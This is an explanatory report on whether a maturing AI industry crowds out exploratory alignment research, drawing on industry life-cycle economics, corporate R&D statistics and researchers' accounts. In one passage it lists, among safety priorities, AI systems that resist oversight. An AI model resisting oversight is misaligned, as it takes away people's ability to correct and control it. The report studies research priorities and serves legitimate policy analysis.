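# Does a Maturing AI Industry Leave Less Room for Exploratory Safety Research?

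## What the question asks

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. It started with a small community of theorists outside the AI industry. Today universities, non-profits and government institutes do this research, as do the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

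Those companies are turning into large businesses. According to an old idea about how industries mature, firms try many products at first because nobody knows which will work. Once most of them have settled on one basic design (economists call it the dominant design), refining it pays better than searching for another, so open-ended research gives way to small improvements. If AI is going the same way, researchers with unusual approaches to alignment may get less money, less computing power and fewer colleagues.

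In February 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* cited ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to large language models, the text-producing systems behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those who worked on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it knew, left after seven years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the whole account and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power and investment.

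Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival called Safe Superintelligence, has made a similar complaint about the whole industry. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that making models bigger had worked so well it "sucked out all the air in the room". Everyone began doing the same thing, he said, and there are now more companies than ideas. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the sharpest version of this complaint about alignment in *What just happened* (2026). He describes a field that once treated alignment as a hard scientific problem but has since largely given up on deep understanding in favour of improving existing systems step by step.

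Not everyone would regret a decline in exploratory research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), quit his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, also values improving safeguards one model at a time, but he told the same publication that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Whether a decline in exploration would be a loss therefore depends on whether methods refined on today's models will keep working on much stronger ones. The history of other industries can help show whether the decline is happening and why, but it cannot show whether those methods will keep working.

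### Four claims

The worry joins four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Industries narrow their research as they mature.
2. The AI industry is maturing in the relevant sense.
3. The narrowing reaches safety research.
4. Nothing outside the companies makes up for it.

An industry of any size or age counts as mature here if its product designs have largely settled, few new firms enter, and firms compete on cost, quality and scale. Sutskever's interview with Patel gives evidence both for and against calling AI mature. He says that when every firm works within the same paradigm, computing power becomes one of the big differences between them, which sounds like competition on scale. But his own company had raised $3 billion to do research with no settled plan for making money, and investors in a mature industry seldom fund such work.

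Safety research might escape a narrowing that affects the rest of a company, if managers shield it. It might also narrow for reasons that have nothing to do with the age of the industry. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, tells a story about two imaginary beginners. Alice spends some months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can pick out the truth. He has small, tangible results to show, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Repeat this across a field and most people end up on the tractable problems, whether or not those are the important ones. The story needs no mature industry, and hardly needs companies at all. (Wentworth thinks the outcome is bad. One reviewer of the essay answered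 that much of what it condemns is sensible prioritising.)

Improvements in AI may also be drawing researchers towards incremental work. A 2026 forum post, *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, drew a long exchange about this, including several replies that appear to be by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist. According to one of these replies, incremental work looks more and more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of real systems come closer to the long-run problems that worried people. So a count could show that alignment research has narrowed, but not why. The cause could be commercial pressure, Alice and Bob, or simply better models to experiment on.

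People outside the AI companies also help set research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. Helping to set an agenda does not guarantee support for unusual work, and the headline priorities for 2026 respond to the past year's events: rising misuse, powerful models that anyone can download, and systems that resist oversight. Outsiders make up for a narrowing of the companies' research only if they back work the companies have dropped and are able to carry it out. A commenter on the *PSA* post doubted that they are able to, since the main companies share less than they used to and few outsiders can study the largest models, let alone train them.

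### Exploratory and incremental research

In exploratory research, nobody can say with confidence beforehand what the result will be, what use it will have or how likely the work is to succeed. Incremental research improves a known method or product on an agreed measure. This distinction is close to the one the organisation theorist James March drew in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) between exploration (search, experimentation, play, discovery) and exploitation (refinement, efficiency, execution). March thought an organisation needs both, because one that only explores accumulates undeveloped ideas and gets good at nothing, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-best method. A fall in exploration is therefore not necessarily bad, since there may have been too much of it before.

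The difference between exploratory and incremental research is also a matter of degree. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out how governments count spending on research and development. Under its rules, an activity qualifies only if it is novel, creative and uncertain in its outcome, among other conditions. Incremental research meets that test too, but its outcome is less uncertain.

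Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began well towards the exploratory end. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they will prefer, and further training pushes the system towards whatever the predictor rates highly. In the second instalment of *What just happened*, Ngo traces the method from its early use teaching simple behaviours in toy environments to language models and then ChatGPT. OpenAI found along the way that its human raters preferred the answers of a model trained like this to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from worked examples. By that stage the technique had hardly changed, but people knew more about what it led to. They had an agreed measure, the raters' preference, and raising it was incremental work.

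Making a company's current chatbot more honest sits towards the other end. The product exists, and a team can count its false statements before and after a change. Yet one participant in the *PSA* exchange argued that people who do this work also learn how to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check, although they often do not publish what they learn. Another was unimpressed, at least where the work amounts to finding a better prompt. They disagree about how widely the lessons will apply, which nobody can tell from the project's title.

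"Exploratory" also differs from "basic", which in official statistics describes research without a particular application in view. Ngo complains that theorists of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) long kept to an unrealistically simple setting because proofs were easier there. Their work was basic research, but rather low-risk. A company that gambles on a strange new product may be doing applied work that is wholly exploratory.

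### Unconventional agendas

Most alignment work at the large companies consists of adjusting a model through further training until it behaves better, and of testing and monitoring the result. An unconventional agenda is an approach that few large laboratories or funders support and whose value is hard to demonstrate on present models. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue of the field by the group Arb Research, describes dozens of approaches, and four of them give an idea of the range:

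- Agent foundations: researchers look for mathematical accounts of agency, decision-making and abstraction that might help in aligning a system far more intelligent than people.
- Complete reverse-engineering: researchers try to break a neural network down into parts and recover the algorithm it runs. This is the most ambitious form of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an output, and some teams have since turned to more modest aims.
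- Guaranteed-safe AI: an AI system would have to produce its plans or computer code together with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.
- Brain-like AGI safety: researchers try to work out which circuits in the human brain give rise to social and moral instincts, in case future AI learns in a more brain-like way.

It is hard to show that such work is worthwhile. One commenter on Ngo's first instalment doubted that intelligence is simple enough to have theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton and of life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks messy whether or not it is. Both positions fit the present evidence. Another commenter, an early contributor to agent foundations, thought the subject had little connection to the AI systems now under development and called it "only" an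 extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. An unconventional agenda can still be a poor bet, and it can also be plodding if its followers spend their time refining old theorems.

Any count of this work depends on how it is defined and what public records capture. The *PSA* post used "alignment" only for direct attempts to align superintelligent systems, and so found almost nobody doing it. The reply, apparently by Christiano, included work on existing models and arrived at a few hundred people. The broad definition at the start of this section, which includes detecting misbehaviour, is closer to the reply's. Public records also miss the earliest ideas. The *Shallow review* says it tried to include work too new to be legible but mostly failed, and ended up with the sort of work that one can already write a paper about.

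### Share and amount, company and field

"Less room" can mean a smaller share or a smaller amount. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 40 of them do exploratory work. Some years later it has 1,000, of whom 100 do. The share has dropped from 40% to 10%, but the number has more than doubled, so someone could use these figures to argue either that exploration has collapsed or that it is healthier than ever. The reverse can also happen. If the field shrinks to 50 researchers and 30 of them do exploratory work, the share rises to 60% while the number falls from 40 to 30.

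The right measure depends on what exploration is for. If a hard problem needs many independent attempts, 100 people are better than 40. But if those 100 must compete with 900 colleagues for the same grants, recruits and machine time, their share matters as well. It also matters whether we count people or computing power, since a team can keep all its people but lose the computing power to test anything. Sutskever thinks this danger is overrated. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed more than 64 of the processors of 2017. Patel replied that people were convinced by the design only as they confirmed it at larger and larger scale. If Patel is right, an unusual idea may need more and more computing power to be taken seriously.

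Both sides of the dispute at OpenAI could be telling the truth. Chen spoke of the share of resources that goes to long-term, foundational research, while the employees cited in The Irish Times spoke mostly of projects that did not involve language models. A company could devote most of its computing power to long-term questions about language models and leave little for other research.

Exploration can also change differently within a company than across the field. March noted that the balance between exploring and exploiting arises for individuals, organisations and whole social systems, and that what is good for an organisation is not always good for the system around it. A researcher who leaves a company to pursue an idea elsewhere reduces exploration at that company but may not reduce it across the field. The field does lose exploration when a researcher gives up speculative work altogether,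 as Garriga-Alonso did. The field can also narrow while the number of exploratory researchers at each company stays the same. If five companies have ten each and all 50 pursue the same idea, the field is exploring less than it would if they pursued different ones.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

| Evidence | What it can contribute | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Reasons why firms would narrow their research, and conditions under which they would not | It gives no sizes: a real effect may be tiny |
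| Statistics across industries | How common narrowing is, and how large | Averages may not fit AI, and "exploratory" is hard to count |
| Histories of Bell Labs and Xerox PARC | How particular owners and managers sheltered open-ended work or ended it | Historians pick famous laboratories, which are not typical ones |
| Drugs and semiconductors | How research changes over decades in costly, science-based industries | Costs, rules and technology differ from those of AI |
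| Nuclear power and cars | What becomes of safety research in particular | Both industries knew their hazards better than AI developers know theirs |
| Measurements of AI and alignment research | Whether shares and amounts are changing now | Public papers leave out unpublished work, and the categories are open to dispute |
| Researchers' own accounts | Motives and refusals that no dataset records | People who left, or who champion a rival approach, speak up most |
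| Tests of funding designs | Whether a given arrangement produces more exploration | Results from other sciences may not carry over to alignment |

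## Economic theories of why research narrows

Economists and organisation theorists have several explanations for why firms give up open-ended search in favour of small improvements. Some depend on the industry maturing, but others apply equally to new companies, so a young AI company narrowing its research does not prove that the industry has matured.

### From many designs to one

In 1905 a car buyer could choose between steam, electric and petrol engines, and between three wheels and four. By the early 1970s American cars still came in many styles, but underneath they were nearly all alike. *The Evolution of Technology*, a history of the car industry, traces this change using a model that William Abernathy and James Utterback developed in the 1970s. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, divides the process into three phases:

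1. Fluid: A few firms sell crude, expensive products that do something new. Nobody knows which features customers will want or which technical approach will provide them, so firms try many designs. Skilled workers make the products with general-purpose tools, and switching to another design costs little.
2. Transitional: As people use the product, firms learn what it is good for. More firms enter, sales grow and one design begins to win. Firms rapidly change their production methods so that they can make it in quantity.
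3. Specific: Most firms have adopted the dominant design and compete mainly on price. They buy specialised machinery that suits this design and no other. Weaker firms fail or merge until perhaps four or five remain, and most research goes into small improvements to the product and to the way firms make it.

Research narrows in the last phase because big changes have become expensive. Ford tried five different engines between 1905 and 1909, in a workshop flexible enough to build them all. It then settled on the Model T and made about 15 million engines of that design. According to *The Evolution of Technology*, when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A, it had to close its factories for nine months and buy 4,500 new machines, and it lost its market lead to General Motors. Managers of such a firm have good reason to be wary of disruptive ideas, and Utterback expects them to reward predictable,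 gradual improvement instead.

Gradual improvement can achieve a lot. Between 1909 and 1955, manufacturers made only incremental changes to the electric light bulb, yet the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to $0.20 and its light output rose by 175%.

The model also does not imply that research budgets shrink as soon as a design starts to win. In the fluid phase, a firm is uncertain both about what customers want and about what will work. Once it knows what they want, it can take bigger technical risks, and Utterback thinks the benefits of research probably peak around then, before price competition reduces profits. Later, the big innovations may come from the firms that supply the machinery, since those firms have more to gain from them. Exploration may therefore move to another part of the industry instead of disappearing.

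The history of European cars shows that firms do not always converge on one design. Europe had high tariffs, national taxes that favoured particular kinds of engine, and drivers who cared more about performance than Americans did. No dominant design emerged for most major systems, including engines and suspensions, and the variety outlasted the tariffs by many years. Americans mostly wanted cheap, comfortable transport, which made it easier for manufacturers to settle on a single design.

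Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant design causes an industry to change or results from the change, according to Murmann and Frenken's (2006) review of the empirical studies, *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*. One study in the review found that aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and that variety otherwise increased as aircraft took on more uses.

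Murmann and Frenken suggest thinking of a complex product as a set of layers, each with its own cycle of trial and selection. One layer can stay fixed while another changes quickly. In AI, companies might have settled on the transformer while still trying very different ways of training models or checking their behavior. Whether the industry has a dominant design would then depend on which layer we look at.

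### Why bigger firms cut costs

Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, attributed much the same pattern to firm size. A firm can apply a cost saving to every unit it makes, so firms with more output gain more from it.

Suppose a $2 million project would cut the cost of a product by $1 a unit. The project would save $10 million for a firm making 10 million units, but only $100,000 for a firm making 100,000. After paying for it, the large firm would be $8 million better off and the small one $1.9 million worse off. Now suppose a new feature would also cost $2 million to develop, but would attract new buyers and earn an expected $3 million for whichever firm developed it. Either firm would gain an expected $1 million.

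The small firm should work on the feature. The large firm should ideally take on both projects, but if it has only one team free, that team should work on the cost saving. Firms therefore put more of their effort into process innovation as they grow.

The large firms' lower costs also push down the price, until small firms leave and new ones stop entering. This reduces product innovation even if no surviving firm innovates less. If 50 firms each develop one new feature a year and only five survive, the industry goes from 50 new features a year to five. Klepper also assumes that firms are good at inventing different things, so the features become less varied as firms leave.

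The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a new feature is worth the same to every firm. This is reasonable if the feature attracts new customers who would have bought from any firm that offered it. But a company with a popular chatbot can offer a new feature to all its existing users at once, in which case product research also pays better for the larger firm. The argument fits computing costs better, because saving a hundredth of a cent on each answer is worth 100 times as much to a company that sells 100 times as many answers.

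### Replacing one's own product

A firm with a profitable product may also hesitate to invent a replacement. If it earns $80 million a year and a new product would earn $90 million but eliminate sales of the old one, the firm would gain only $10 million a year from the switch, while a newcomer would gain the full $90 million. If the firm could add $15 million by improving the old product at the same cost, it would do that and leave the new one to others.

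In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) proved a version of this for inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. He compared a monopolist that no rival can challenge with an independent inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. If the invention would raise the monopolist's profit from P to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. The independent inventor can collect all of P′ in royalties if the invention cuts costs drastically. If the cut is smaller, the inventor collects the cost saving on everything the industry sells, which is still more than the monopolist would gain, because a monopolist charges more and sells less.

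This result does not show that monopolists prefer small inventions, though people sometimes read it that way. In a simple example, a product costs $8 to make. Customers would buy 9 million units at a price of $1, and a million fewer for each extra dollar. A monopolist makes the most profit, $1 million, by charging $9 and selling 1 million units. The table compares what two inventions would be worth.

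| Invention | Gain to the monopolist | Gain to an independent inventor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cuts the cost from $8 to $7 | $1.25 million | $2 million |
| Cuts the cost from $8 to $2 | $15 million | $16 million |

The independent inventor always gains more than the monopolist, but the difference is never more than the monopolist's old profit of $1 million, which hardly matters for a big enough invention. Arrow's monopolist therefore has a weaker incentive to invent anything at all. To explain why a monopolist would turn towards small improvements, we have to add the assumption from the $80 million example that an improvement preserves the old profits while a new product destroys them.

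The monopoly must also be secure. Arrow treated a temporary monopoly, which newcomers with better inventions can still challenge, as closer to competition. If a rival is about to make the old product obsolete, the firm will lose its $80 million whatever it does. It then has as much reason as the newcomer to develop the replacement.

### Research that others can copy

Around 1960, Arrow and another American economist, Richard Nelson, each explained why firms spend too little on research that others can copy. In his survey *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) emphasised that inventors respond strongly to the prospect of profit. But the benefits of a discovery often go to people who did not pay for it.

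Arrow gave the example of someone who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high temperatures. The discovery benefits everybody who then uses the metal for this reason, and also the next inventor, who thinks of testing related metals. No workable patent system could make them all pay. The information is also hard to sell privately, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for nothing. The problem is worst for basic research, since its results are useful mainly for doing more research. He concluded that governments or other bodies that do not seek a profit would have to pay for much of it.

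Whether firms will pay for research depends partly on market structure. If a project costs $5 million and is worth $20 million to an industry of ten equal firms that share the benefit, each firm gains $2 million and none will pay for the project alone. A single firm that owned the whole industry would pay for it, because it would gain the full $20 million. Arrow accepted that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of its inventions, although this has to outweigh its reluctance to lose existing profits. The copying problem therefore exists in industries of every age, and it could even ease as an industry matures and fewer firms remain.

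Arrow also gave a reason to welcome some narrowing. When research on a problem begins, researchers have little evidence to favour one approach over another, so it makes sense to try many. As results come in, they can drop the least promising. Researchers in a field that started with 20 approaches and now pursues five may have learned which ones work.

Nelson later came to think that this reasoning treated research too much like a gamble with known odds. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006), he pointed out that often nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took, let alone estimated its chance of success. Experts disagree about the best way forward even in fields with strong scientific foundations, so he thought rapid progress needs many people pursuing competing ideas, with the winners identified afterwards. If he is right, funders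 should be slower to drop an approach just because it looks unpromising.

### Getting better at the familiar

In his account of exploration and exploitation, March argued that organisations narrow because they learn from experience, a process that does not depend on patents, prices or a product to protect. Refining a familiar method brings quick, clear results, while the benefits of exploration arrive later, are less certain and often go to another part of the organisation. Each success with the familiar method makes the organisation better at it, which makes the next success more likely. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when people first try it.

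He used a computer simulation to show how too much agreement can stop an organisation from learning. In it, fifty people hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions, and their organisation has an official view on each, which starts blank. People gradually adopt the official view, which in turn shifts towards the beliefs of those who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the answers are wrong. Organisations generally end up with more correct answers when people adopt the official view slowly, because that view can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it.

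In another version, the correct answers changed from time to time. An organisation whose staff never changed did well at first but eventually did no better than guessing. If each person had a 10% chance of leaving in any period, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was new to the organisation. March warned that turnover helps much less if the organisation hires people who already share its views. The simulation is very simple, and nobody in it runs experiments, but it gives one reason why a company could stop exploring without any manager deciding that it should.

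### How long a company can wait

Exploration also takes time to produce value. Suppose a known method yields 1 unit of value a year. A new method yields nothing for three years while people develop it, then has a 0.2 chance of yielding 3 units a year. If it fails, they go back to the known method.

Over T years the known method yields T units. Someone who tries the new method gets nothing for three years and then, on average, 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units a year, or 1.4(T − 3) in total. This exceeds T only if T is greater than 10.5 years. For a chance of success p, the threshold is 3 + 3/(2p) years:

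| Chance that the new method works | Exploring pays off beyond |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 18 years |
| 0.2 | 10.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 years |

In this calculation, a short time horizon narrows research even if the company and the whole industry are new. A start-up with enough money for four years should keep using the known method even if the new one is certain to work, because four years of the known method yield 4 units, while the new one would be in use for only one year and yield 3. A researcher who expects AI to become dangerously powerful within five years might reject a slow, speculative approach for the same reason.

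Improving the known method makes exploration even less attractive. If practice raises its yield from 1 unit a year to 2, and the new method still has a 0.2 chance of yielding 3, the time horizon needed to justify exploring rises from 10.5 years to 33. The growing skill at familiar methods that March describes and a short horizon can therefore reinforce each other.

The example is harsher than real life in one way, because people in it must stop using the known method while they explore. A company could assign a few people to the new method and keep everyone else on the old one. But the people working on the new method would still need salaries and computing power, and someone would have to be willing to wait for their results.

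### Why exploration might survive or return

Large, profitable firms may be able to wait longest for research to pay off. In 1912, the economist Joseph Schumpeter gave entrepreneurs the leading role in innovation. By 1942 he put more weight on large enterprises, which can pay for expensive research and expect to keep some of the profits. Bell Labs, which belonged to America's telephone monopoly, is the usual example.

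A firm that expects to lose its position soon has less to gain from an invention. VoxEU (2025) describes a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in which each innovator displaces the last and knows that someone else will displace it later. That prospect discourages innovation, although growth can continue. Arrow pointed out that a large corporation with many small projects can insure itself against risk by using the successes to cover the failures, though he thought this only an imperfect solution.

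Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, suggested that Schumpeter's early view is right about new product technologies, while Schumpeter's later, conflicting view might hold for process innovation, standard products and large systems. If so, secure profits would pay for plenty of research, but much of it would be incremental.

Competition can also encourage exploration. March considered a contest in which only first place counts. A firm with average prospects gains by making its results more variable when it has many rivals, because one of them will probably do exceptionally well and beat a safe, slightly above-average performance. It gains nothing this way against a single rival. A company in a crowded race might therefore choose a risky project over a safer one with a better average result. This reason for exploring weakens as an industry shrinks to a handful of firms.

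Narrowing may also be temporary. Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman, who studied how technologies change over long periods, described a cycle in which a breakthrough sets off a period of ferment, with rival designs competing until one becomes dominant. Firms then make incremental improvements until another breakthrough reopens the search. In a passage that Utterback quotes, they call the move from ferment to order more a sociological matter than an engineering one. The winning design need not be the best technically, so a later search may find something better.

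When the search reopens, however, it often does so outside the established firms. Utterback draws on research by Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel on established firms facing a new technology. Typically the technology came from outside the industry, often from a new firm, and outsold the old technology within five to fourteen years. Most of the established firms worked on the new technology, sometimes with great skill, but kept putting most of their money into the old one. IBM, for example, was slow to use what its own laboratory had found. The laboratory was years ahead of everyone else in developing a simpler, faster kind of processor known as RISC, but Sun Microsystems brought out a workstation based on the idea three years before IBM did.

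### Predictions for AI companies

These theories show that research can narrow, and we can use them to decide what to look for at AI companies. To learn how often research narrows, we need evidence such as counts of patents and publications.

| Cause | What AI companies would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant design | Once they build models in much the same way, turn from new kinds of system to cheaper and more reliable versions | Very different designs keep appearing long after sales have become large |
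| Cost savings that grow with output | Spend a rising share of research on cheaper answers as they gain customers, while smaller firms leave | The largest companies shift their research towards new products |
| Profits from an existing product | If safe from rivals, put off systems that would make their best-selling models obsolete | Secure companies readily replace their own products |
| Copying by rivals | At any age, favour alignment work that improves their own products over theory that would help everyone | They pay generously for general theory and publish it |
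| Growing skill at familiar methods | Find untried approaches less attractive each year, especially if they hire like-minded people | Long success with one method does not reduce their interest in others |
| Short horizons | Narrow their research when money or time is short, however young they are | Companies with two years of funding explore as much as those with ten |
| Secure profits (Schumpeter) | Explore more as they become richer and safer | Exploration falls as profits become more secure |
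| New breakthroughs (Anderson and Tushman) | Narrow their research for a time, then face a new round of search, often led by newcomers | A breakthrough arrives and nobody tries rival designs |

Arrow's and Schumpeter's predictions conflict most clearly for a rich company with no serious rivals. Arrow argued that its existing profits discourage it from inventing, while Schumpeter argued that they pay for research that poorer firms cannot afford. Both could be partly right if the company funds exploratory work and then makes little use of it, as IBM did for a while with RISC. Such a company would look more adventurous if judged by its number of research projects than by its number of new products.

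Several theories predict that the share of exploratory research will fall. This could result from growing sales, growing skill, a shortage of time, or researchers sensibly dropping ideas that had failed. The remedy depends on the cause. Public funding would help with research that rivals can copy, and longer grants would help people who cannot wait for results. Hiring people with different views might help an organisation that has become so good at one method that it neglects others. The decline may need no remedy if the abandoned approaches had a fair trial and failed.

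## Statistical studies across industries

According to the usual version of the life-cycle theory, firms in a mature industry innovate less than firms in a new one, and put more of their effort into cheaper production (process innovation) than into new products. *How does innovative activity change as industries mature?* (McGahan and Silverman, 2001) tested this on American patents from 1981 to 1997. According to Datz's *Innovation Looms Large*, the results contradicted the theory. Mature industries patented at least as much as emerging ones, and process innovation made up at least as large a share of innovation in emerging industries as in mature ones. Leading firms in mature industries were also just as innovative as those elsewhere. McGahan concluded that it is more useful to ask how open an industry is to new technologies than what stage it has reached.

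These studies used the number of firms in an industry to judge its maturity. In one version of the rule, described in *Innovation Determinants over Industry Life Cycle* (Tavassoli, 2012), an industry matures when the growth rate of its number of firms over three years falls below 3% of the rate over the previous three. An industry that went from 100 firms to 200 and then gained fewer than six in the next three years would count as mature.

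This is good evidence that mature industries keep innovating, but much weaker evidence about whether they keep exploring, since a firm can file 50 patents on small refinements. Separating product innovations from process innovations doesn't help much, because a product innovation can also be incremental, such as a phone with a slightly better camera.

Findings about product and process innovation can depend on how patents are classified. Davison (2026), in *Product and Process Innovation in the U.S. from 1980-2015*, used machine learning to classify patent claims as product or process. The process share was low at the start of a firm's product life cycle, peaked in the middle and then settled at an intermediate level. Larger firms also had a higher process share, as Klepper's theory predicts. But both patterns disappeared when Davison classified the patents in other ways.

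### Which industries count as mature

Tavassoli studied about 3,100 Swedish firms with ten or more employees, using a survey that covered 2002 to 2004. A firm counted as innovative if it spent money on innovation and earned some of its sales from new or improved products. Such firms were most common in mature industries:

| Stage of the industry | Firms | Innovative firms | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
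| Growing | 1,058 | 354 | 33% |
| Mature | 1,591 | 657 | 41% |
| Declining | 453 | 104 | 23% |

These are raw shares, and a product counted even if it was new only to the firm that sold it, so some of these firms were probably copying others. Tavassoli focused more on which firms innovate at each stage. Larger firms were more likely to innovate in mature industries, while size made no clear difference in growing ones. This fits the idea that small firms do best before a design has settled. Skilled staff also seemed to matter more in mature industries, although Tavassoli had expected them to matter most in growing ones.

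Spending on innovation was most strongly linked to sales of new products in growing industries, where the estimate was 0.24, compared with 0.17 in mature ones. Judging by the paper's significance levels, a gap of that size could easily be chance, though it might mean that the spending pays better in growing industries.

Sorting industries into stages is a bigger difficulty. Tavassoli classified them by how often new plants outnumbered closures between 1990 and 2004, then tried two other methods, one based on the average number of plants gained and the other on employment. The three methods gave the same stage for only 23 of the 59 industries. Fishing was growing by one method, declining by another and mature by the third. All three classed telecommunications (which the statistics combine with the post) and computer manufacturing as declining, although both technologies were changing fast.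 The main results were similar whichever method Tavassoli used, but the number of plants in an industry is a poor guide to whether its technology has settled.

Researchers could instead look for a dominant design, but Murmann and Frenken found that they disagree on what one is. Abernathy required a design to spread through almost the whole industry. Anderson and Tushman required it to hold more than half of new sales for at least four years, so nobody can identify a dominant design until at least four years after it first passes that share. Other researchers look at how a product's main parts fit together, regardless of its sales.

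Researchers also disagree about the level of detail at which to identify a dominant design. Abernathy dated the petrol engine's victory over steam and electricity to 1902, but he also identified the V-8, an eight-cylinder engine layout, as a dominant design in the 1930s, so a study of car makers' research in 1920 could treat that year as either before or after the dominant design. Some researchers apply the theory to any technology free of interference from patents, while others apply it only to complicated manufactured goods or mass markets. A researcher who finds no narrowing after a dominant design can therefore always argue that they chose the wrong dominant design.

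### Fewer papers and more patents

Scientific papers are a better sign of open-ended research than patents, because a firm has less to gain directly from publishing them. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, used papers to measure research and patents to measure development. They linked 452,297 articles to about 4,600 publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006. Over that time, the average number of papers from companies that published fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

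Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. To remove this effect, Arora and colleagues followed the same companies over time. Those that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% a decade, from 19 papers a year to about 14. Their papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Drug and energy companies published more papers overall but fewer in the top journals. The pattern was similar in Europe.

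Investors also came to value this research less. Arora and colleagues compared each company's market value with its stock of past papers, allowing for its patents and research spending. Among companies with established research programmes, each additional paper was associated with about $900,000 of extra market value in the first decade and $295,000 in the second. The value of patents did not fall. These figures are correlations, and a company may publish more because it is thriving, but that alone would not explain why the link weakened for papers and not for patents.

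The value of companies' existing expertise fell, so the authors tentatively concluded that companies were getting less benefit from doing research themselves. If research had simply become more expensive, that expertise should have become more valuable, as existing houses do when building costs rise. Companies were still using science. Their patents cited scientific papers more often than before, and the average age of those papers stayed at about ten years.

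### Did companies just stop publishing?

Arora and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that companies did as much research as ever and kept the results to themselves, though they could not rule this out completely.

The biggest fall in publishing was in influential journals, which carry mostly basic research. This suggests that secrecy was not the main cause, since a secretive company should first stop publishing applied work, which rivals can use. However, as the authors acknowledge, a company can safely publish an applied result it has already patented, which weakens this argument.

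They also examined nearly 27,000 acquisitions. A buyer that wanted to do research in secret would still pay extra for a company with good scientists. In the earlier half of the period, buyers did pay more for companies with more papers, but in the later half this premium almost vanished. They went on paying for patents. (Only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything, so the estimate for papers rests on a small part of the sample.)

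The third reason comes from spending data, which do not depend on what anyone publishes. According to the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, research fell from 28% of corporate research and development spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009. This is the most convincing of the three reasons, although separating research from development takes some judgement. The agency's figures also show that American companies' total spending on research grew slowly in real terms, even as its share fell.

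### Competition, narrower firms and a division of labour

In an earlier working paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) looked for causes and found that where competition from Chinese imports increased, companies did less science and spent less on research and development but became more likely to patent. The researchers took this to mean that competition pushes companies to use and protect the knowledge they have rather than create more.

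Companies that concentrated their sales in fewer lines of business also cut back on science. The difference in publications between the companies that narrowed most and least equaled 87% of the average company's output. Nelson had suggested a reason decades earlier: a company with many kinds of products is more likely to be able to use whatever its basic research turns up.

Both findings are correlations. A company that has decided to give up long-term research might sell off its less profitable divisions as part of the same plan. The evidence on Chinese imports is mixed. The 2018 article cites a study of European firms that patented more when they faced Chinese competition and a study of American manufacturers that patented less, which conflicts with the working paper's result. The article lists competition, narrower firms, impatient shareholders and the growing ease of buying inventions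 as possible causes, but does not test them.

If inventions are easy to buy, a company can cut its own research and still benefit from research done elsewhere. Arora and colleagues describe a division of labour in which universities do the research, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large companies develop and sell the products. In one survey they cite, 49% of innovating American firms said that their most important new product had come from outside. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) gives the example of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the basic science, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna worked out how to deliver the vaccine safely, and Pfizer, an established drug company, handled testing, production and distribution.

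Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) argue that small firms and universities cannot fully replace the old corporate laboratories, which brought several disciplines together on a scale large enough to solve big technical problems. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Has the division of labor hindered knowledge integration and productivity growth?* (2019), they write that university research tends to follow curiosity, so it needs more work before it is useful. If buyers will not pay for scientific ability alone, a start-up has to find money to keep going until it has a patent or a product.

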